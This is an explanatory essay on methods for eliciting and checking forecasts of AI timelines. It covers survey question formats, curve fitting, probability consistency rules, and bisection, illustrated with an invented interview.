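Howard Raiffa taught bisection in his 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis*, and Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues cover it in their 2006 handbook *Uncertain Judgements*. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual has a version called the interval technique. *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992) examines its use by scientists and engineers in a formal assessment of nuclear risk. A questioner can also bisect the time or the capability between today and the end state, but that is a different exercise.

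With this method, an error in the median carries over to both quartiles, because Priya finds them by splitting the halves on either side of it. The median and quartiles also reveal little about very early or very late dates unless the interviewer keeps splitting. Anyone who gives "never" more than a 25% chance cannot name a year for the upper quartile. A web tool from the University of Nottingham, which also asks for a median and quartiles, has a related problem. Users must first set limits that they are certain contain the answer, which is impossible for a milestone that may never happen.

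### The gap between formats in ESPAI

ESPAI randomly assigned each person one of its two formats and used that format throughout to avoid confusion. Because the assignment was random, a large and repeated difference between the groups must come from the format.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group after only 17. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 17-year gap between formats in 2023 was larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast for HLMI, which moved from 37 years away in 2022 to 24 in 2023. Many readers took that shift as a major change of opinion among researchers. The change was real, since even the fixed-years group's 34 years was shorter than the previous year's 37.

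The gap also appears for milestones other than HLMI. On ESPAI's question about automating the work of a retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of people named that year or an earlier one for a 50% chance, according to Adamczewski.

Grace and colleagues "do not know if one framing is more accurate", so they give both equal weight. The published HLMI date, 2047, is therefore a compromise between two groups whose answers differ by a factor of two.

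Abbas and colleagues tested the equivalents of the two formats outside AI in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008) and found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the values of the quantity, which corresponds to fixing the years. Answers in that format were more accurate and precise, and they did better on monotonicity, the rule that a cumulative probability can't fall as the value rises. Participants were also slightly faster with it, and most preferred it. This is only weak evidence for ESPAI's later dates, because the advantage was slight and the participants reached their answers through a series of comparisons, whereas ESPAI's respondents typed numbers into boxes.

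ESPAI's experiment shows that the question's format affects the answers, but it doesn't show why. One possible cause of the gap is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. Staël von Holstein and Matheson list it among the biases that an interviewer should counteract. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years on the form, as in the HLMI question, may assume that these are the sensible dates to consider and spread the probability across them. Having to name a year for 90% may push a respondent towards accepting that the milestone will arrive reasonably soon. If anchoring is the cause, naming 5, 10 and 20 years instead should produce earlier dates.

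### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three answers give no probability for most years. Analysts need the missing probabilities to combine the two formats and to compare surveys from different years, because "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one survey and 2033 in the next. ESPAI's analysts filled the gaps with the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today, rise towards 100% and can have a long tail of late dates. A shape k and a scale θ (in years) determine the curve.

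F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and their three probabilities.

For example, Adamczewski reports that the fixed-probabilities group's median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9, the curve fits these closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. It also gives probabilities for the years the other group was asked about.

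| Chance of HLMI within | Fixed-years group, median answer | Fixed-probabilities group, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 24% |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% |
| 40 years | 50% | 81% |

This is only an illustration, because ESPAI's analysts fitted curves to individual answers rather than medians, but it puts the two formats on the same scale. The group asked for years was much more confident that HLMI would have arrived by each date.

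A fitted curve can also imply beliefs that the respondent doesn't hold. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't include a chance that the milestone never happens. The curve in the example reaches 99% after a century. A person who gives a 90% chance within 50 years may well think there is a 10% chance that the milestone never happens, and the curve would misrepresent that view.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three answers. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98%. The squared error is small, but the curve badly misrepresents what the respondent believed, because it lowers the chance of waiting longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

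Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the group's combined forecast hardly changed, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable. Poor fits matter more when testing a single person's consistency, because two fitted curves may contradict each other even when the person's answers don't. A test should therefore start from the answers.

### Allowing for "never"

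Surveys that ask for years need some way to record the view that a milestone will never arrive. Müller and Bostrom offered "never" as an answer. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, left the answer open-ended and counted anything above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed their survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and some confirmed in the comments that they meant "never". All 15 gave such an answer for AI that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, and five also gave one for AI that could do half of them.

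The researchers left these answers out because they couldn't analyse them numerically. Their published curves therefore describe only the people who gave a date, and make the whole group look more confident than it was. Keeping such answers, however, can distort the mean. In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was 100 years, but the mean was about a million because some people entered enormous numbers.

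LEAP's eighth wave avoided both problems by asking panelists for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year they expected if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the overall chance of AGI by that date.

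| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. If the probability is spread evenly over those 15 years, the unconditional median falls halfway through them, in about 2057. The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition. Readers could easily take that to mean an even chance by 2050, when the answers imply about 40%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then.

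Combining panel medians in this way is only approximate. The median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second, and experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it later if it does. The institute could get a better figure by calculating each panelist's probability for each year and then taking the median. The dates also come from a question that fixes the probabilities, the format that produced the earlier dates in ESPAI.

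### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The wording of a question can matter even when it doesn't ask for a date. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each one as "best matching" the general level of progress. Panelists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, plan and book a week's family holiday, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots in that scenario could load a dishwasher in some homes.

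Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panelists might treat the slow scenario as a minimum and so expect more progress than they otherwise would. Bouchard thought this scenario already described AGI or something close to it, and wanted the lowest option to be one in which AI more or less stagnates. Murphy and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, had summarised it as progress levelling off near current capabilities. Given these different readings, panelists probably interpreted it differently too.

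Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied, though not officially for the institute. He argued that "best matching" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario, and that panelists could understand this. He said more scenarios would lengthen the survey and make the answers worse. The team had tried adding a section on current capabilities, but that had the same drawbacks. Other questions in LEAP allowed for very low impact. He added that some panelists took the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought the slow scenario had already happened.

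Another commenter argued that the results were reassuring because experts had given the slow scenario only 28%, which suggested that most of them didn't see it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that the results from one version of a question can't show how much its wording affected them, and pointed out that the gap between HLMI and FAOL was found only because ESPAI used two versions. Bouchard is right. Murphy's reply makes the question easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the three options had no effect on the answers. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option with little or no progress.

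A separate problem is that Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, when panelists had instead forecast the share of the panel that would choose "rapid". Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, under which the best answer is the average, 26%. Under absolute error, it would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

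At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published averages may mix shares with probabilities. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the form of the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a panel vote gives a result that it can score. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also ask panelists for their own probability of each scenario, which would show what the experts believe.

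### Percentages and odds for very small risks

During the same dispute, Bouchard cited a much larger effect from an earlier study by the institute, on the risk of human extinction. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read examples of unlikely events with their odds, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and then had to answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

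The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the odds format caused the drop. In the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter expected the odds format to have much the same effect with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for rare events such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events such as elections. Another commenter had the opposite intuition.

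The result could also cast doubt on ESPAI, where the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons not to draw that conclusion yet. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, although they had presumably had more time to notice if 5% were far too high. And even if the effect turned out to be common, the lower answers might not be more reliable.

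These are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 15 million, but they don't explain why people from one sample gave such different answers. Many of them may have had no settled probability for extinction, in which case the question largely determined the number they gave.

In AI timelines, the problem is most likely to affect the small probabilities people give for early dates and milestones that seem remote. When ESPAI asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, the median answer was 2%. Some of those who answered 2% may have meant 1 in 50, while others may have meant only "very unlikely". An interviewer can restate the answer as odds and ask whether the person still accepts "1 in 50".

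## When several forecasts contradict each other

A person's forecasts for different milestones may conflict. A contradiction is a set of forecasts that breaks the rules of probability or logic, so the forecaster has to change at least one of them. A tension is a set of forecasts that someone can consistently hold only if they also believe something surprising, such as that AI progress will suddenly slow down. If they can explain why they believe it, they can keep every forecast.

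### How to test for a contradiction

Suppose milestone A is AI that can wire a new house, and end state B is AI that can do every human job. B includes A, so only three outcomes are possible by any given date: neither, A alone, or both. A forecaster's answers imply a probability for each.

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| Both have happened | P(B) |
| Only A has happened | P(A) − P(B) |
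| Neither has happened | 1 − P(A) |

Forecasts contradict each other if they imply a negative probability for any combination of outcomes. For example, suppose B can't happen without A. Someone who gives A a 40% chance by 2035 and B a 50% chance is implying a −10% chance that only A happens by then.

The same test works for any number of forecasts. They contradict each other unless you can give each logically possible outcome a probability of zero or more, so that the probabilities add up to 100% and reproduce every forecast. With more than a few milestones, checking this takes a computer, but it is a routine calculation called linear programming.

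If event B can't occur without event A, B can't be more probable than A. This rule checks a single pair of forecasts, and it is one of ten that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* to test AI forecasters on questions whose outcomes weren't yet known.

On a timeline, the rule applies at every date, so it isn't enough to compare medians. Omar, whose median for AI doing every human job was 2035, might add these forecasts for house wiring:

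| Chance by the end of | House wiring | Every human job |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 25% |
| 2035 | 60% | 50% |
| 2050 | 90% | 75% |

His median for house wiring is earlier than 2035, so the medians are in the right order. But he gives AI a better chance of doing every human job by 2030 than of wiring houses, which is one part of one job. The same contradiction appears in his dates, because his lower quartile is 2030 for every job and later than 2030 for wiring. Every percentile of A, including the quartiles and the median, must be no later than the same percentile of B. People can easily break this rule when they are very unsure about the end state and fairly sure about the milestone, because the early percentiles of the wide forecast can then fall before those of the narrow one.

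### Conditional forecasts

Two more rules apply when a forecaster also says how likely B is if A happens. The first is the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose someone gives AI a 40% chance of doing house wiring by 2030 and, if that happens, a 50% chance of doing every human job by 2030. Because AI can't do every human job without doing house wiring, the chance that it does every human job by 2030 is 50% of 40%, or 20%. If the person also puts that chance at 35%, this contradicts their other two answers.

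Both forecasts have to be for the same date. If the 35% were for B by 2035, the forecasts would not contradict each other, since AI might first wire a house in 2032 and do every job by 2035.

The product rule extends to longer chains, but each probability must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Three steps at 70% each then give a 34% chance of completing all three. If the forecaster gave each 70% without assuming the other steps, the chance of completing all three could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. An interviewer who multiplied the numbers anyway might wrongly conclude that the forecasts contradict each other.

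The second rule, the law of total probability, covers the case where B can happen with or without A:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

The overall forecast for B is an average of the forecasts for B with and without A, weighted by the probability of A, so it has to lie between them. Someone who gives B a 50% chance if A happens and 30% if it doesn't can't consistently give B 55% overall, however likely they think A is.

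This rule is useful for timelines that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives the end state a 50% chance by 2030 without a slowdown, 20% with one, and 35% overall. These numbers are consistent only if the chance of a slowdown is 50%. If the forecaster then puts that chance at 10%, the overall forecast should be 47%, so one of the four answers has to change. The inconsistency appears only when the forecaster is also asked how likely a slowdown is.

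Forecasts made at different times don't have to obey any of these rules, because the forecaster may have learned something in between.

### How large a contradiction is

Suppose a forecaster gives A a 40% chance of happening by 2035 and B a 50% chance, even though B cannot happen without A. The forecaster is willing to buy or sell, at those probabilities, tickets that pay $1 if the event happens by then. A trader buys a ticket on A from them for 40 cents and sells them a ticket on B for 50 cents, gaining 10 cents. The trader keeps the 10 cents if neither event happens, and also if both happen, because the two payments cancel out. If only A happens, the trader gains another dollar. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that only forecasts that break the rules of probability are open to one.

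Paleka and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of how serious a contradiction is. They calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market that uses the forecaster's probabilities as its opening prices. If A has probability a and B has a higher probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

For 40% and 50% this comes to 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a set of answers as failing. For 40% and 45% it is about 0.003, which could easily result from rounding to the nearest 5%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. If A has 1% and B has 11%, they also differ by ten percentage points, but the profit is nearly six times as large.

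The researchers allow for small errors because even a good forecaster gives slightly different answers to the same question on different occasions. They chose the cut-off themselves, so an interviewer could reasonably use another. The interviewer needs to find out whether the person, on seeing the conflict, corrects a slip or can't decide which answer to give up.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured the same kind of profit in AI forecasts about the stock market. Contradictions were common and often large, and they were worse where the questions had richer logical links, even for models that did well on simpler sets. People may differ from language models here, but the result is a reason to include conditional questions in a test as well as pairs of dates.

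### Tensions in the yearly chance

Forecasts that pass every test above may still need explaining. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Tomas, another invented forecaster, gives the end state a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2060. The probability rises over time, as it should, so there is no contradiction. But his answers imply a yearly chance, meaning the chance that the end state arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. If this chance is constant over a period of n years, it equals

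1 − ((1 − F₂)/(1 − F₁))^(1/n)

where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities at the start and end of the period. For the four years to 2030, the yearly chance is about 16%. For the next thirty it is about 0.7%, more than twenty times lower. If it had stayed at 16%, the chance by 2060 would be over 99%.

The calculation is exact, but deciding how large a change needs explaining takes judgement. An interviewer can set a threshold in advance, such as a threefold change between neighbouring periods, and ask for a reason whenever a change exceeds it.

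Tomas could have several good reasons. AI developers have been using several times more computing power each year, and they can't keep this up indefinitely. If the end state arrives when computing power reaches some unknown level, the yearly chance is high during the rapid growth and falls afterwards. Each year of effort without success also suggests that the problem is harder than it seemed. A framework from the funder Open Philanthropy for setting a starting probability of AGI allows for both effects. It considers the years of effort, the number of researchers, the computing power used, and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. But failure alone would usually lower the yearly chance gradually, and Tomas's falls abruptly.

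A better explanation for an abrupt fall is that current methods will either succeed soon or not at all. An essay on timelines from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) attributes the difficulty of getting language models to do humanlike work to fundamental capabilities they lack. Tomas might think developers have a 50% chance of supplying those capabilities, and so reaching the end state, by 2030. If they fail, he might think the field needs a new approach that has a 0.7% chance of succeeding each year. Together, those beliefs produce his forecasts of 50% and 60%.

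An interviewer can check whether Tomas believes this by asking what chance he would give the end state of arriving by 2060 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. His earlier answers imply 20%, because he gave 50% to everything after 2030, including "never", and 10% to the years from 2031 to 2060. If he says 20%, his forecasts are consistent and he has explained the tension. If he says 50%, he has contradicted himself, because his overall forecast for 2060 should then be 75%, not the 60% his earlier answers imply.

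### Tensions in the speed of progress

A person's dates for several milestones also imply a speed. Time horizons are convenient for this because they have a numerical scale. Suppose a forecaster gives these median dates for the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time:

| Time horizon | Median date (end of year) | Doublings since the row above | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
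| 8 hours | 2026 | – | – |
| 128 hours | 2028 | 4 | 6 months |
| 2,048 hours, about a working year | 2048 | 4 | 5 years |

The implied speed falls by a factor of ten after 2028. The forecaster might expect computing power to run short, or think that year-long projects depend on abilities that shorter tasks hardly use. They might also reject the scale, and Fithian's finding that tenfold increases in task length don't always add the same difficulty gives them some grounds to do so. But they would still have to explain why the later doublings are so much harder.

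Forecasts can also seem inconsistent because they imply a sudden acceleration, or because they lack an expected one. A person who expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 but not to do every human job until 2060 needs to explain what will hold it back for 32 years. One possible answer is the need to build robots. If so, their dates for robotics milestones should be late too, and an interviewer can ask for those dates.

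### Why medians can't be subtracted

The speeds in the table come from subtracting one median date from another. This gives a rough idea of the pace a person expects, but it can make consistent forecasts look contradictory, because the median gap between two milestones may not equal the gap between their median dates.

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. The numbers are years from now.

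| | A arrives | B arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second future | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Third future | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| **Median** | **5** | **11** | **2** |

The median dates for A and B are 6 years apart, but the median gap between them is 2 years. The forecaster has made no mistake, because each median comes from a different future. A's median of 5 years comes from the second, B's median of 11 years from the third, and the median gap of 2 years from the first. The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean gap. A arrives after 5⅓ years on average and B after 8⅔, and the average gap is 3⅓ years.

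The mismatch can be larger still. If A and B arrive in years (5, 5), (5, 11) and (11, 11), their medians are again 5 and 11, but the median gap is zero. So the median gap can be short however far apart the two median dates are. To find out how long someone expects the wait between two events to be, an interviewer has to ask directly, for example by naming a year for A and asking when B would follow.

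### The gap between Metaculus's two dates

This false alarm may explain a puzzle that Metaculus readers have raised several times. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, compared the site's median dates for its two main questions on AGI. The median was 14 April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and 26 January 2031 for the first "general" AI, about 57 months later. Yet a separate question about the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligent AI had a median of only 25.8.

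One reply pointed out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, so the three numbers could differ even if the same people had answered all three questions and each person were consistent. That is correct, and the answers to the gap question are skewed enough to make a large difference plausible. At one point, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) showed a median of 30 months, quartiles of about 8 and 120 months, and a 12% chance of more than 600 months. Those figures imply a mean of at least 97 months, more than three times the median.

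Other replies suggested that different people had answered different questions, or that some had forgotten to update old forecasts. Later figures partly support these explanations. In late October 2025, the forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027, and the forecast for general AI was June 2033. The table compares these forecasts with the post's figures and with a set that Metaculus displayed in 2026.

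| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months between the dates | Median on the gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Apr 2026 | Jan 2031 | 57 | 26 |
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 68 | 33 |
| 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2030 | 38 | 28 |

Between the last two rows, the time between the two dates shrank by 30 months, but the answer to the gap question fell by only about 5 months. In 2026 the gap question had 357 forecasters, while each of the date questions had at least 1,800. The smaller and less active group could easily have failed to keep up. By November 2026, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to 15 April 2030. If the date for weakly general AI has not changed, the two dates are now about 31 months apart, which is close to the answer to the gap question, so the forecasts may no longer contradict each other.

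One reader thought Metaculus might have too few forecasters, with too little motivation, to remove contradictions between its forecasts. Traders in a market could profit from a contradiction until prices moved to remove it, but Metaculus users can only enter better forecasts of their own.

The definitions may also differ. The post's author believed that the gap question used the same definition of strong AI as the second date, but was unsure which definition of weak AGI it used. If its weak AGI is harder to build than the "weakly general" system, the gap would start later and be shorter. But the gap ends at superintelligence, which Metaculus defines as matching the best humans at any task. This is a higher standard than the one for general AI, so the gap should be longer, if anything, which makes the low answer harder to explain.

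The site's totals can't show which of these explanations is right, or whether any one person contradicted themselves. To find out, someone would have to look at the people who answered all three questions at about the same time and ask them what combination of dates they expect.

### Whether the end state requires the milestone

The rule that A must be at least as probable as B holds only when B is impossible without A. The definitions sometimes guarantee this. For example, an AI that can do every human job can wire a house. A small change in wording can remove the guarantee. LEAP's AGI only has to do mainly non-physical work, so a forecaster can consistently give it a 50% chance by 2035 and house wiring a 10% chance. Metaculus's "general" AI has to assemble a model car but, unlike its "weakly general" AI, doesn't have to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it could arrive first.

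Adoption can also change the order in which milestones arrive. ESPAI's end states require only that machines could do the work, so they may arrive before robots wire houses for paying customers. A milestone that depends on a test may come late, or never, because nobody has run the test. For example, if METR had not added longer tasks in November 2026, AI could have become able to do every human job without ever receiving a measured time horizon of a month.

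More often, a forecaster treats A as a necessary step because it seems easier than B. This is risky because AI's abilities are so uneven. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the median forecasts in ESPAI's 2016 survey were mid-2021 for AI folding laundry as well as the best humans and 2066 for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. It would have seemed reasonable to assume that laundry had to come first.

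AI has since done far more than the second task required. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 17-million-line proof in a language that computers can check, which independent mathematicians verified with several programs. In July 2026, Sunday Robotics reported that its robot folded laundry with 99% success in homes it had never seen, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026). That reliability is impressive, but the milestone in the survey was folding laundry as well as the best humans do. Either two milestones that researchers had placed 45 years apart arrived within months of each other, or the supposedly easy one has not arrived yet.

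Physical abilities are uneven as well. A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a 2026 competition in Beijing, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung, in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box*, still considers sorting out and folding a crumpled T-shirt a better test of whether robots are ready for everyday life. Forecasters can also misjudge how far away such skills are. The roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years off when he devised a series of household challenges for them, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the challenges within months.

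An interviewer can avoid guessing about the order by asking for it. Metaculus has a question of this kind, on whether people will upload a human mind to a computer before AGI arrives, and its 92 forecasters gave that a 0.5% chance in 2026. Once a forecaster has said how likely B is to come before A, a looser rule applies at every date:

P(B by that date) ≤ P(A by that date) + P(B comes before A)

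Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and the end state a 50% chance of arriving by then. These forecasts contradict each other if the end state can't arrive without the milestone. If the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI skips the milestone or reaches it only after the end state, the forecasts are consistent only if all of that 10% falls in futures where the end state has arrived before 2036 and the milestone hasn't. A forecaster who finds that hard to believe would have to raise the 40% or lower the 50%.

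## Bisection: questioning the path between today and the end state

Someone who gives only an end date has made no other forecast that could conflict with it. An interviewer could ask them to date a long list of milestones, but most of the answers might reveal nothing unusual. Bisection uses each answer to choose the next question. The interviewer splits the path from today to the end state, looks for the part where the person expects surprisingly little or much to happen, and splits that part again. Priya's interview instead split the probability for a single milestone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that some studies have linked that method to overconfidence.

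### Splitting the time or the capability

To bisect time, the interviewer chooses the years and the person describes what AI can do:

1. Ask for the person's median date for the end state. Suppose it is 2050.
2. Find the year halfway there. From the end of 2026 that is 2038.
3. Ask the person to suppose that the end state does arrive in 2050. What can AI do by the end of 2038, and what can it still not do?
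4. Compare the two halves. If almost all the progress happens in one of them, or the person can't say what happens in one, split that half at 2032 or 2044 and ask again.

The supposition in the third step keeps the person to one possible future. Without it, they might describe 2038 while imagining that the end state arrives in 2040, and 2044 while imagining that it arrives in 2070. Within one future, the gap between two dates is also the time that passes between the two events, which may not be true of the gap between two median forecasts. The interviewer can repeat the exercise with an earlier and a later end date.

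To bisect capability, the interviewer asks for dates:

1. Ask the person to name a capability about halfway in difficulty between what AI can do now and the end state.
2. Ask for its median date.
3. Work out the pace on each side of that date, and choose the half where it looks odd.
4. Ask for a capability midway through that half and for its date. Continue until the person can explain the pace or can't think of anything in between.

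Both procedures require the forecaster to be available to answer questions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expresses the wish that Anthropic had also published intermediate predictions, since without them outsiders have to reconstruct the path themselves.

### An invented interview

Nadia, an invented economist, gives 2050 as her median date for AI that can do every human job. In December 2026, an interviewer bisects the range of capabilities between current AI and that end state.

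Nadia decides that completing a month-long software project without help is about halfway in difficulty between today's AI and the end state, and dates it to 2028. This leaves 22 years for the second half, so the interviewer asks for a capability midway through that half. She chooses the ability to do nearly any job that people do entirely at a computer, and says 2031. The remaining part still looks slow, at 19 years. For its midpoint, she chooses a robot that can wire a new house, and says 2034.

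| Capability | Nadia's date (end of year) | Share of the difficulty covered | Years since the row above | Share covered per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do today | 2026 | 0 | – | – |
| A month-long software project | 2028 | 1/2 | 2 | 25% |
| Nearly any computer job | 2031 | 3/4 | 3 | 8% |
| Wiring a new house | 2034 | 7/8 | 3 | 4% |
| Every human job | 2050 | 1 | 16 | 0.8% |

The interviewer can't find the gap by subtracting 2034 from 2050, because both are medians. So the interviewer asks Nadia when AI would be able to do every job if robots could wire houses by the end of 2034. She still says 2050. When the interviewer asks for a milestone midway between the two, she can't think of one.

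She now has the last step taking 16 of the 24 years, though she estimated it to be an eighth of the difficulty. Her dates are in the right order, so they don't contradict each other, but they are in tension with that estimate. To resolve the tension, she can explain what would take 16 years, revise a date or change a definition.

### What could fill sixteen years

Nadia's best explanation may be that the last few jobs are much harder to automate than the rest. The end state requires every job, so the slowest one determines the date. Suppose 70 kinds of job remain in 2034, and that each year AI has a 25% chance of mastering any given one that is left, independently of the others. It would master half of them in about two and a half years. But the chance that it has mastered all 70 after t years is

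(1 − 0.75^t)^70

and this doesn't reach 50% until about 16 years have passed. Nadia could therefore expect steady progress on every remaining job and still expect to wait until 2050 for the last.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away* (2021), a commenter gave a real example of this kind of difficulty. Getting software to transcribe about 75% of spoken words correctly had been fairly easy, but identifying the speakers and spelling made-up names had been much harder. The commenter thought people impressed by AI's feats overlooked problems like these, because demonstrations show only what AI can already do.

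The calculation depends on the jobs being hard for different reasons. If AI can't do any of the 70 because it lacks the same ability, it will master them all at about the same time, and the expected wait is much closer to two and a half years than to sixteen. The interviewer should therefore ask Nadia to name several of the jobs and explain what makes each one hard.

She might instead answer that the last step depends on a single discovery that could come at any time. If she gives it a constant chance of about 4% a year, the median wait is 16 years, and she has no midway capability to name. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) compared this kind of uncertainty to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the winning roll. But this answer commits Nadia to giving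 the end state about a 20% chance of arriving within five years of the house-wiring robot, and the interviewer can ask whether she does.

The main argument against a long last step is that AI will by then be doing AI research. Nadia expects AI to be able to do nearly any computer job by 2031, and AI research is mostly done at a computer. The remaining steps should go faster, but in her forecast the pace drops to a fifth. In the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted, Cotra argued that AI could speed up AI research even if it stayed worse than people at transferring skills between fields, because developers could train it directly on machine learning engineering. Erdil thought there was a substantial chance that persistent deficiencies would prevent AI from fully automating that research or greatly speeding up progress in semiconductors. Nadia can't easily use Erdil's argument, because she would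 have to explain why those deficiencies hadn't also kept AI from doing other computer jobs in 2031.

She has a better reply if much of the remaining work is physical. Suppose the last step needs 12 years of building and testing machines, followed by 12 years of research at today's pace. If AI triples the speed of only the research, the step takes 12 + 4 = 16 years. If it triples the speed of both, the step takes eight years and the end state arrives in 2042. Her forecast would then depend on how much AI could speed up physical work, for example by testing designs in simulation, which the interviewer could ask about.

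The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says a common mistake is to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, which means making many small changes and keeping those that help. If the last step needs new ideas, AI that excels at small improvements may shorten it less than Nadia's interviewer expects.

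### Revising a date or a definition

Nadia may decide that she can't explain the gap and that one of her dates is wrong. Perhaps she picked 2050 long ago because it was a round number that seemed safely distant, and didn't revisit it after becoming more optimistic about software. In that case, the argument about AI research is a good reason to move the end state to, say, 2040. But the earlier dates may be wrong instead. She might have dated the house-wiring robot after watching an impressive demonstration, without considering old buildings, awkward attics or the need to get every connection right. Moving that milestone to 2044 would leave only six years for the last step and keep her end date at 2050. An interviewer can't tell from the interview which date should change, so treating the end date as the error adds the interviewer's own opinion.

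She could also say that she and the interviewer meant different things. Perhaps her 2034 robot wires one house in a laboratory test, while "every human job" means reliable work at a normal price. One person who answered Kokotajlo in 2021 made a similar distinction. They expected the AI products under discussion to appear first with error rates that start-ups would accept but larger companies wouldn't, and allowed roughly another five years for more robust versions.

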